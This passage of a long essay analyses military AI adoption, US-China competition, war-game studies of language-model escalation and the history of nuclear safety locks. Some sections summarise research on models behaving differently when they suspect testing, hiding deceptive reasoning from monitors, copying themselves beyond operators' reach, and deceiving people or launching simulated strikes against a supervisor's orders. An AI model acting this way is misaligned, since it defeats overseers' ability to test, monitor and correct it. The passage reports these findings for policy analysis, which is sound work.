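This test would miss almost any build-up in AI alone. AI spending would have to jump from $5 billion to $40 billion in a year to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget by five percentage points. Software costs much less than ships and aircraft, so two countries could react sharply to each other's AI without changing either's total budget much. Scharre also pointed out that AI spending is hard to measure, because AI is a general technology like electricity and its cost is spread over many programmes.

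Scharre thought the competition was better described as a security dilemma than as an arms race, but that it could still lead armed forces to skip tests or hand over too many decisions to machines. He advised governments not to claim that there was an arms race, since other states might respond by taking shortcuts. Open Philanthropy, a donor worried about catastrophe, helped pay for this piece of defence AI policy research, which argued against the language critics complain about.

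Scharre returned to the subject in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He put AI at about 1% of the department's budget and said that this wasn't even a priority, let alone an arms race. He described a contest to adopt AI instead. He thought the best American AI companies might be six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but that the US military was at least five years behind the companies, and perhaps ten. He therefore expected the country that learned to use the technology well to gain more than the country that invented it first. Both of his figures predate the department's January 2026 strategy, so they don't reflect spending under it.

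If Scharre is right that adoption decides the contest, his argument gives critics some support. Advice on how to organise, buy and train for AI costs very little, but it would address adoption. Rivals may also find it worth copying. Chinese strategists study American policies and practices as well as weapons, and a published account of how a US unit got AI to work could be useful to the PLA too.

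### China's other reasons for wanting AI

Two armies can buy the same technology in the same decade without either responding to the other. China has several reasons to want military AI that don't depend on what the US does.

Two of the PLA's reasons for wanting AI do not depend on what the US Army does. The first is that its leaders do not fully trust their officers to make good decisions. Probasco and colleagues think this makes software that advises commanders especially attractive to them. The second is control at home. The PLA asked for systems that recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, and for tools that recover deleted data from phones. It also asked for portable equipment to make deepfakes (convincing fake images and recordings) for use in Tibet.

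Chinese industry also has its own reasons to pursue military AI. Kania (2020) observed in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that the weapons China described as autonomous or intelligent had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, the study of contract awards mentioned earlier, identified 1,560 organisations that had won AI-related work from the PLA. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties were still the leading contractors. These organisations have jobs and budgets to protect, and would look for AI projects even if international tensions were lower.

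Military AI also develops through other countries' wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes Ukraine as a laboratory for it. Russia's Lancet drones carry small computers that recognise targets in the last part of the flight. Ukraine's Avengers system identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone video. The war has cut the development time for such equipment from years to months.

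China can learn directly from the war in Ukraine, since it supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. It also shares battlefield lessons with Russia, Iran and North Korea. Testing Iranian drones in Ukraine has led to improvements in weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. One of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues read was for software to translate Ukrainian texts quickly. Israel has used AI to support military decisions, and some of the Chinese writers in *The US Factor* thought China was behind Israel and Russia, as well as the US, in putting AI to practical use.

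Kempkey and colleagues think it almost certain that these wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. But they consider it an open question whether this feeds an arms race that makes war between great powers more likely. Cheap drones may favour defenders, which would make attack less tempting, and much of the new spending may be ordinary modernisation that would have happened anyway.

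Their caution about the second claim applies equally to the critics of American policy research, who also have to show that one country's progress changes another's plans. The wars could explain such changes instead. A Chinese officer who has watched drones stop tanks in Ukraine can see that AI is important without reading an American strategy document.

### Does competition make rivals less careful?

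The evidence so far is about speed. There is much less evidence that American adoption makes China careless.

Probasco and colleagues found that many PLA requests gave companies only three to six months to deliver. These short deadlines don't necessarily mean the PLA is panicking, because the requests were mostly for small trials, and a quick trial can show that something does not work before the military relies on it. Many of the requests also excluded companies less than three years old, which is a cautious rule.

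Some Chinese military writers have openly argued against haste. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of what AI could do might harm the PLA's modernisation and cause confusion. But they were in a small minority. Nearly all the articles in *The US Factor* called for urgent action.

American success can also lead China to impose more controls. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground to the US and about threats to its ideology and government. China responded with rules for generative AI. Those rules were meant to protect stability at home and aren't evidence of how the PLA tests weapons, but they do show that alarm about a foreign rival doesn't always lead to fewer safeguards.

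Armed forces can also skip tests without foreign pressure. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, the US military carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow. That airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the need to meet a funding deadline. If investigators found that the PLA had skipped tests of an AI system, they would still have to determine whether the cause was fear of the US, budget pressure or a general's ambition.

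The theory remains plausible. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, once asked what the US would do if its competitors used machines that made worse decisions than people but made them faster. An army that expected to lose because it was slow might well remove some human checks. It would probably be most willing to do this during a war, and its peacetime purchasing records would be poor evidence of how it would behave then.

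### Systems, strategies and think-tank reports

Of all American actions on AI, the military's use of a system should be the hardest for China to ignore, since that system could affect the outcome of a war. But AI is much harder to count than ships or missiles, so states may rely more on what their rivals publish about AI than on what they publish about other weapons.

This may help explain why the best evidence of a Chinese reaction concerns an official strategy, the Third Offset, which was mostly a statement of intent when Chinese writers began to worry about it. A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, gives a more general version of their reasoning. It calls for China to strengthen its ability to fight with AI, promote international rules, and look for ways to cooperate with the US.

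It is harder to identify a response to the department's January 2026 strategy. The journal articles in *The US Factor* end in 2022 and the purchasing documents in 2024, so neither collection could contain one. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), an article by a Peking University scholar published in June 2026, describes an American push to speed up the use of AI in defence and notes that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster progress too. But an academic's article is not an official reaction, and China had already told its armed forces to accelerate their use of AI in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

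Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it might start one or make people less willing to take precautions. States have acted on exaggerated or uncertain fears before. Scharre gives the example of the First World War, when German worries about French work on poison gas helped persuade Germany to develop its own. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

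According to *The US Factor*, American claims that China was winning the AI race helped motivate the Biden administration's restrictions on selling it advanced chips. People in each country can then treat the other's alarm as evidence that their own is justified. Most of the Chinese writers thought their country was behind, at a time when many Americans were saying it was ahead.

Of the things that might trigger a Chinese response, think-tank reports are the hardest to connect to anything China has done. Chinese researchers and officers do read them. Chinese scholars writing on nuclear stability cite Bernard Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age*, a 1959 RAND study, and the PLA has asked for AI that can summarise foreign think-tank reports and news of policy changes, technology and epidemics. But an officer can read a report without changing a budget because of it. Brodie's book is best known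 for its case for deterrence, so Chinese readers of American strategists may learn about restraint as well as weapons.

A think tank is more likely to affect China indirectly, by changing American policy. CSET's analysis influenced the US decision to restrict China's access to chips, although Helen Toner, who leads CSET, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that she thought the purpose of the restrictions had since become muddled. The restrictions affect Chinese companies that can't buy chips, whether or not anyone in Beijing has read the analysis.

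Think tanks can also raise alarm in the US about what China's military is doing. Probasco and colleagues explicitly concluded from the PLA's short deadlines that the Pentagon should reform its purchasing and set the conditions for rapid experiments. They also recommended talks with China about using decision-support software responsibly, so their study could encourage both competition and caution.

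There is strong evidence that Chinese strategists watch American military AI. There is also reasonable evidence that the Third Offset affected the PLA's priorities, though its effect is hard to separate from AlphaGo's. It is plausible that American adoption makes China adopt AI faster than it otherwise would, but the studies can't establish this, because the evidence would look the same if both countries were responding to advances in AI. AI improved rapidly after 2012, and two large, wealthy armed forces would probably both have adopted it anyway. There is little evidence that American adoption makes the PLA careless, or that think-tank publications provoke it directly.

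The size of China's reaction is just as uncertain. The Chinese articles and purchasing records don't show whether China responds to an American advance with a smaller advance of its own or a larger one. In the simplest race model, this determines whether a larger American lead helps or harms.

### Signs of restraint

China need not always respond by arming if the two governments can agree on limits. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Toner told Wiblin that the US sent some of its best AI policy specialists, while China sent diplomats who were experts on America and knew almost nothing about AI. She thought the meeting had gone neither terribly nor very well.

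In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The public statement was useful, but it required little of either leader, since neither was planning to let AI make that decision. It included no inspections and did not cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response. Such AI could mislead a president who still made the final decision.

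By September 2025 Toner thought the two governments were barely talking. Because the US usually wanted talks more than China did, China could suspend them to show displeasure or demand something for resuming them. American diplomats also remembered a 2015 agreement in which China promised to stop stealing American companies' secrets. The general view in Washington was that the theft had resumed within months.

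Relations then improved somewhat. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The incident channel could help prevent a mistake from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either military may buy or use.

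Some Chinese experts had been asking for such a dialogue. Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for international security in Beijing, argued that AI safety should be on the agenda whenever US and Chinese leaders meet, because instability caused by AI in one country can spread to others. Probasco and colleagues think talks could eventually produce shared norms and minimum technical standards for software that advises commanders, though they do not expect binding agreements.

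China's habit of copying the US could also help. *The US Factor* describes American rules for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons as an example that China and others might follow. If Chinese officers study how the US adopts AI, they may also study how it tests AI and when it refuses to use it. Defenders therefore have a reason to welcome a Chinese reaction, provided the American practices are worth copying and the department keeps to them.

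## What dangers does military use of AI add of its own?

Even if China ignored everything the US military did with AI, faster adoption might still make a catastrophe more likely. Weapons could fail or pursue the wrong goal, and commanders could take bad advice from software in a crisis. The Defense Department could also get used to lower safety standards, or change how companies build frontier AI.

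### Unreliable weapons and misaligned ones

Faulty military software killed people long before modern AI. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, describes two failures of the American Patriot air-defence system. In 1991, a software timing error prevented a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members.

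Accidents like these led to decades of investment in testing. Testing worked reasonably well for ordinary software because engineers could trace the rules the program followed. They can't do this with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data and may contain trillions of learned numbers. Its performance can also collapse in unfamiliar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Engineers who keep adjusting it to pass those tests may make it worse in the tropics, and might not find out until it is used in a war there.

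CNAS argues that misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong objective, needs to be treated separately from these reliability problems. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong targets, it will only get better at finding them. Testing may not reveal the problem, because the wrong objective can produce the right behaviour in every test. The errors can also add up. A mediocre logistics program wastes some supplies, but one that consistently optimises for the wrong thing could leave a serious weakness throughout the system.

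In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the right-hand end. A military system trained to win simulated battles might likewise not learn to avoid a wider war if starting one never counted against it in training.

Frontier models may also conceal bad behaviour during tests. In some tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. The department could therefore see good behaviour in tests and learn little about how a model would act in a real operation.

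CNAS gives several reasons why misalignment may be more likely in war. War produces situations missing from the training data, and enemies try to disrupt AI systems. Models also learn from fiction, in which military AI often turns on its operators, and there is some evidence that such stories affect their behaviour. These reasons are plausible, but CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little to test whether a military setting makes models misbehave more.

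Military work also conflicts with the usual approach to alignment, which trains models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An intelligence assistant must withhold secrets from people without clearance. A model that plans operations may have to help deceive an enemy, and some systems will help to kill. Developers would have to teach a model to deceive only when an authorised person orders it to, and to stay honest with its own commanders. Some companies now write rules about whose instructions a model should follow and within what limits. But a model that learns to deceive for one purpose may do so for others, and its developers may find this hard to detect.

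The Patriot accidents killed 31 people in total. An accident of that size becomes a catastrophe only if it starts something larger, such as a war. Other military uses of AI could lead to catastrophe more directly. CNAS is most concerned about models that can carry out cyberattacks and models that help build other AI. A model that can hack might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer shut it down, and a model that helps build other AI might pass its flaws on to its successors. Armed forces may face the danger from hacking models early, because they have a particular reason to use the models with the strongest hacking skills and to connect them to the open internet.

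In a 2025 paper reviewed in MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, Dubber and Lazar argue that military cyber agents could threaten critical infrastructure without being superintelligent. An agent that spreads pieces of itself across many computers could reassemble after defenders removed some of the pieces. They also argue that AI can already help with every stage of a cyberattack, so someone only has to combine the tools. If they are right, advice on integrating existing AI could matter as much as a new model.

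### Language models in simulated crises

AI could help cause a war through the advice it gives, even if it controls no weapons. Officials have begun using language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to plan for crises and suggest courses of action. Researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries to test how aggressive that advice might be.

The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, one of five models played all eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, which companies normally use to make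 models behave better. But peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. All five models are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent had no way to know it was an accident.

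| Model | Games with nuclear signalling | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

Both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, but signalling includes alerts and demonstrations, so this is not the rate of nuclear use. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the program had made its choice more extreme. Gemini chose all-out war once. The models never used any of the eight options to concede or surrender, even when losing.

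Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country that could destroy a rival without any risk of retaliation. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so it had no need to attack. With English prompts, four of the models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a nuclear strike in all 30 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs. When the prompt was in Japanese, Sonnet's rate fell to zero. With the English prompt, telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese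 lowered it to 37%. A user might never suspect that an instruction about which language to reason in had affected the advice.

But the scenario strongly encouraged launching. Touchent presented it as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Its instructions said that leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians.

The largest of these experiments produced much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios with different countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, produced it with Scale AI, which sells AI to the military. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten nuclear use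 in between 8% and 22%.

All three of these 2026 experiments tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's scenario, where the rules made launching the surest way to win. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, which each had a winner and a loser. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' questions about escalation, where there was nothing to win. Because so much depends on the rules, we can't use any of these rates to predict what the model would advise in a real crisis.

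Inconsistency is probably a more useful finding. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once could easily mistake a chance result for an answer the model gives consistently.

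*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes even more worrying results from experiments by Xu and colleagues on 12 models newer than those in the 2024 study. In simulations, some models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. The models controlled nothing real, but the results suggest that misalignment and escalation could occur together.

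### Can better instructions solve the problem?

Some researchers think the warnings are exaggerated. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. They asked it to think about ways to reduce tensions before it acted, which cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to balance its aims against the risk of provoking an opponent cut the score by 28%. Lowering the setting that controls how random its answers are cut the score by 48%.

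In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter uses this result to argue that some critics overstate the danger because they test ordinary chatbots without the adjustments a responsible user would make. He expects systems designed for the military to do much better, and says excessive scepticism could delay useful technology and help less scrupulous competitors. He also criticises companies that claim their models can immediately replace intelligence analysts, and wants the Defense Department to have its own experts check such claims.

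The experiment shows that a fixed tendency to escalate is not the only explanation for the earlier results. But it used one small model and ten simulations for each setting, and even with the best prompt the model became more aggressive during the game. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the countries achieved their other aims, so part of the improvement may have come from giving way when a firmer response would have been wiser. The remedy also depends on users wanting restraint, and a commander determined to win could easily add instructions that have the opposite effect.

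These experiments can't show whether AI would make a war more likely. Most don't compare AI with people, and an American president in Payne's games might also have escalated. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive, but MINT Lab reports that they sometimes resembled the experts overall while differing on particular actions.

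Real advisers can also ask for more information, talk to allies or propose a conditional offer. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers to a sample of questions about arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 cases and proposed some form of conditional cooperation each time. Above all, the simulations turn a model's answer directly into an action. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a person would have to accept a model's advice before it led to their use.

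### Would officers follow the machine's advice?

People can rely on a machine too much (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). Automation bias would make a model that recommends escalation more dangerous. Algorithm aversion would protect against such a model, but it might also lead an officer to ignore a correct warning that a target was a hospital.

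Very few experiments have tested this with soldiers. Defense One (2026) described one by researchers from Georgetown, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy at West Point, who compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a military target with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. One hypothesis was that the pressure of battle would make soldiers more willing to trust faulty advice. A survey can only partly test this, since cadets answering questions in peacetime are not exhausted or under fire.

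Some evidence weighs against the fear that people will trust AI blindly. An abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack might cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the software's recommendations made people less averse to them and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully. If officers behave the same way, they will be most suspicious of AI in some of the cases where a mistake would be worst.

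Officers' scepticism about AI in a survey offers limited reassurance, because participants don't risk a court martial or a lost promotion, and armed forces may reward deference to AI in practice. According to Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, a commander who trusts his own judgment and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say he used the best tool available.

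Speed may matter too. Ukraine's Avengers system identifies a target about every 50 seconds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that people overloaded with data may just click "accept". An experiment that gives someone one recommendation and time to think about it would miss the effect of this overload.

Scepticism also cannot help an officer who never sees the alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several targets and gives too much weight to the software's choice, from a "triage trap", in which the software has already removed some options. Suppose software reduces 40 possible responses to a crisis to the three it rates most effective, and a private message to the other government is among those it removes. The commander could carefully assess all three and never consider the message. War on the Rocks mainly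 blames institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over judgment, so a better model alone would not solve the problem.

### Could AI reduce mistakes and civilian deaths?

People also make terrible mistakes in war, and a fair comparison has to include them. Tired analysts miss a school in a photograph, and frightened soldiers fire at the wrong vehicle. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that AI could process large amounts of sensor data, reduce the mental burden on soldiers and make weapons more precise. Software that reliably recognised friendly aircraft might have prevented the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Early-warning software better at dismissing false alarms could make nuclear war less likely.

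The case for these benefits rests more on what the technology could do than on measurements from real wars. MINT Lab found little evidence in the works it reviewed about what happens when armed forces use AI. Greater accuracy could also lead to so many more strikes that the gain is cancelled, an effect known as risk compensation. Whether armies would strike more often depends on their orders and on how many targets they couldn't reach before.

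Reducing civilian deaths would be good whatever the effect on catastrophic risk. It would lower that risk only in some cases, for example if the deaths were avoided by preventing a mistaken attack that might have drawn in another country. An AI system could also make ordinary strikes more accurate while making a rare disaster more likely, and people tracking civilian casualties would not see the added risk until the disaster happened.

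### How safe is safe enough?

Adopting AI could also weaken the standards by which the department judges such trade-offs. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) blame AI companies and AI safety organisations for weakening these standards. Both researchers work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk, distinguished measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers could estimate how many people a nuclear power station might kill, but in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide how many deaths were too many. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. The US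 developed such limits during a nuclear arms race, so competition with a rival did not require it to abandon them.

No government or international body has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken advantage of this gap. If China's victory in an AI race could be disastrous, or if AI could end humanity in the wrong hands, a few deaths from an unreliable American system may seem acceptable for the sake of staying ahead. The people making this argument often build or promote the technology themselves, and in effect they are making the decision that Starr wanted to leave to the public.

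Khlaaf and Myers West say a change of vocabulary, which they call "safety revisionism", helps this happen. In traditional engineering, safety means preventing a system from causing harm, and engineers must demonstrate it for a particular use. In AI, the word often refers to alignment or to a model's capabilities. AI companies have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but use them more loosely. A general-purpose model could then appear to have passed the sort of inspection a missile must pass, though nobody has shown that it is safe enough for targeting. Because civilian industries sometimes adopt military safety standards, the weaker standards could spread to them.

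The department's January 2026 strategy gives a clear example of this reasoning when it states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That statement is about urgency, though, and does not mention human extinction. The AI Now argument would be stronger with an example of a system that the department approved under a lower limit because of pressure from safety organisations. Its evidence is mainly about history and language, so it supports a warning better than a claim about how much harm has already occurred.

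Many people who fear extinction want to stop or slow AI development, so that fear doesn't automatically lead to lower standards. It supports faster adoption only when combined with the belief that an American lead would prevent extinction, and the race models discussed earlier show how uncertain that belief is.

*Off Target*, which was partly funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), complicates both sides' arguments. It calls for much more demanding evaluation of military AI, which hardly looks like an attempt to lower standards. But it also describes the urgency of recent American policy as "appropriate", and Khlaaf and Myers West could see that as the concession that lets officials keep the urgency and postpone the evaluation.

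They also reject average human performance as a standard for military AI, because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. This argument is convincing for rare disasters, because a system that makes half as many mistakes as a person could make all of them on the same day. It is less convincing for routine work that people already do badly. If software would greatly reduce the number of mistaken strikes, delaying its use until it meets a fixed limit could also lead to deaths.

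### Does military money drive frontier AI?

In the summer of 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Panter sees such partnerships as part of a shift towards using AI for higher-level questions, such as planning for crises. These agreements are small by the industry's standards. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if the department spent the full $800 million in one year, that would be about 0.1% of the four companies' planned spending.

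The department's total spending on AI is larger but harder to measure. By Scharre's 2025 estimate, AI receives about 1% of the department's budget. With a budget of $1 trillion, that would be $10 billion, or 1.4% of the companies' figure. The strategy of January 2026 may have raised AI's share of the budget, but even five times as much spending would be only about 7% of the companies' figure. Much of the money also goes to drones and other equipment that does little to advance frontier models.

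The comparison is rough, because the companies' figure covers investment in data centres and other facilities, while the department mostly buys products and services. A contract can also matter more to a young company than to Google. Still, the difference is so large that military demand is unlikely to be the main driver of frontier development. CNAS attributes developers' probable underinvestment in alignment to competition for market share, which would continue without the department. Critics who say that advice on military adoption speeds up the race to superintelligence therefore need to show that it does so through something other than military spending.

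### Secrecy, talent and terms of use

One danger is that military use could make AI research more secretive. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that classified funding could prevent university researchers from publishing their work or collaborating with foreigners. Governments might also restrict AI researchers' travel because civilian discoveries are so easy to use in weapons. These restrictions could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they could also keep a discovery about misalignment from the companies and foreign governments that need it, and stop outsiders from finding mistakes in it.

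The same paper raises the concern that military programmes will draw in civilian researchers, sometimes without clearly telling them or letting them opt out. The effect on safety would depend on what those people would otherwise have done. An engineer who leaves a frontier company to improve drone navigation might slightly slow the development of superintelligence, whereas a safety researcher who moves to a secret weapons project is probably a loss for safety. Alignment specialists are scarce, so moving a few hundred people could affect safety even when a few hundred million dollars would not.

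As a customer, the department can also influence how developers train their models. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and this sometimes reveals a plan to deceive the user. If officials refuse to buy any model that shows such reasoning, CNAS warns, developers may train their models to hide it. The models would then look safer but be harder to monitor. If a company used the same model for military and civilian customers, this could harm civilians too, as could training the model for authorised deception.

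Military contracts can also put pressure on developers to loosen their terms of use. A developer may forbid customers to use its models for certain weapons or kinds of surveillance, but a competitor can win the contract by accepting more uses. Disagreements over how reliable the models were contributed to the department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. The contract itself may matter little to a large company, but access to government work, official approval and avoiding retaliation can matter much more. Companies might then relax their limits for every customer, or train models to refuse fewer dangerous requests.

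## How could research for the department make its AI safer?

Defenders of this research can accept every danger described so far, because they think the department will run most of those risks with or without their help. Their argument has four premises:

1. The US military will adopt AI whatever outside researchers do.
2. How it adopts AI is still open, and some ways are much safer than others.
3. Officials listen to people who help them achieve their own goals.
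4. Some of those people will press for safeguards.

If all four are true, researchers who help the department can make its AI safer than it would otherwise have been, though they may also speed up its adoption of AI.

### Would the department adopt AI anyway?

Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy and co-founder of CNAS, argued in *AI Is Already at War* (2023) that nobody can stop American progress in AI, because the mathematics is available everywhere, many people have the skills, and companies expect large profits. These are good reasons to expect AI to keep improving, but they don't show that the military will use it soon. Flournoy also described a department that was struggling to adopt AI. It had too few people who could test or buy it, and most of its buyers had trained to purchase submarines and jets. A useful tool that appeared in 2023 might have to wait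 for the 2025 budget.

Flournoy wanted Congress and the department to remove these obstacles, which would have been pointless if the military were going to adopt AI at the same speed anyway. More plausibly, the military will adopt AI eventually, but people can still affect when and how widely. Critics mostly object to speeding up adoption.

The department's adoption of AI has since become harder to slow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the value of federal AI contracts rose by more than 1,200% between 2022 and 2023, driven by defence spending. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told the Army to put AI into command and control at its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. One more report in favour of adoption probably changes little after that order.

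Defenders who say officials are so set on adoption that advice can't affect its speed need to explain why advice would affect its safety. One answer is that adoption already has powerful supporters, including companies, commanders and the secretary, while few people inside or outside the department lobby for better testing. Advice may therefore have more effect on testing than on the speed of adoption.

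There is also good evidence that armed forces can choose how to use the same technology. US Navy warships have long had an automatic mode that shoots down missiles arriving too fast for people to respond, but a person has to switch it on. Scharre told Rodriguez that such modes had seen little use in combat. The Soviet Union handled a much simpler system badly. In the 1980s it built VRYAN, which was supposed to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its officers partly on how much information they collected, so officers filled the system with bogus reports, a problem that better software would not have solved.

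Researchers who want to influence how the department uses AI have their best chance in peacetime, because war would leave it fewer choices. Scharre expects armed forces to adopt whatever works on the battlefield, and he knows of no practical way to limit the speed of warfare.

### Fred Iklé and the locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons provide the strongest precedent for the claim that officials will accept safeguards from people they trust. In October 1958, Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, finished a study of how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without permission. RAND then worked mainly for the Air Force.

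Iklé later recalled that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon. That airman could have caused a nuclear explosion on his own. Iklé recommended that two people always share responsibility for critical controls and the military fit weapons and missiles with coded locks.

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) also proposed that weapons make more use of environmental sensors, which measure conditions such as acceleration and pressure and keep a warhead from arming unless they match those of a real attack. A missile warhead, for example, might arm only after strong acceleration, then free fall, then the forces of re-entry. A fire or a fall from a truck would not produce this sequence.

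RAND sent Iklé to brief the Pentagon. According to Iklé's account, which appears in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), General Curtis LeMay heard about the study and ordered officers to carry out every recommendation. If Iklé remembered correctly, a researcher from the Air Force's own think tank persuaded one of the most hawkish officers of the Cold War, who would probably have ignored a peace campaigner.

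Other accounts give LeMay and RAND less credit. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reported that the military strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared a lock might stop a weapon from working in a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. But members of Congress worried about American weapons in Europe, some of which were partly held by allied forces, and demanded tighter control. Engineers at Sandia, a government laboratory, built a prototype lock.

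President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, more than three and a half years after Iklé's study. A list of official papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* shows that the project received the highest national priority in March 1963, and that a memorandum about locks for Minuteman, an intercontinental missile, followed that August.

Both accounts could be partly true. LeMay may have introduced the two-person rule quickly because it needed only an order, while the locks had to wait for engineers to develop them and a president to approve them. But Bellovin doesn't mention Iklé, and other people were discussing the same dangers in 1958. Iklé's study was important in the history of nuclear safety, but nobody knows how much later the locks would have arrived without it.

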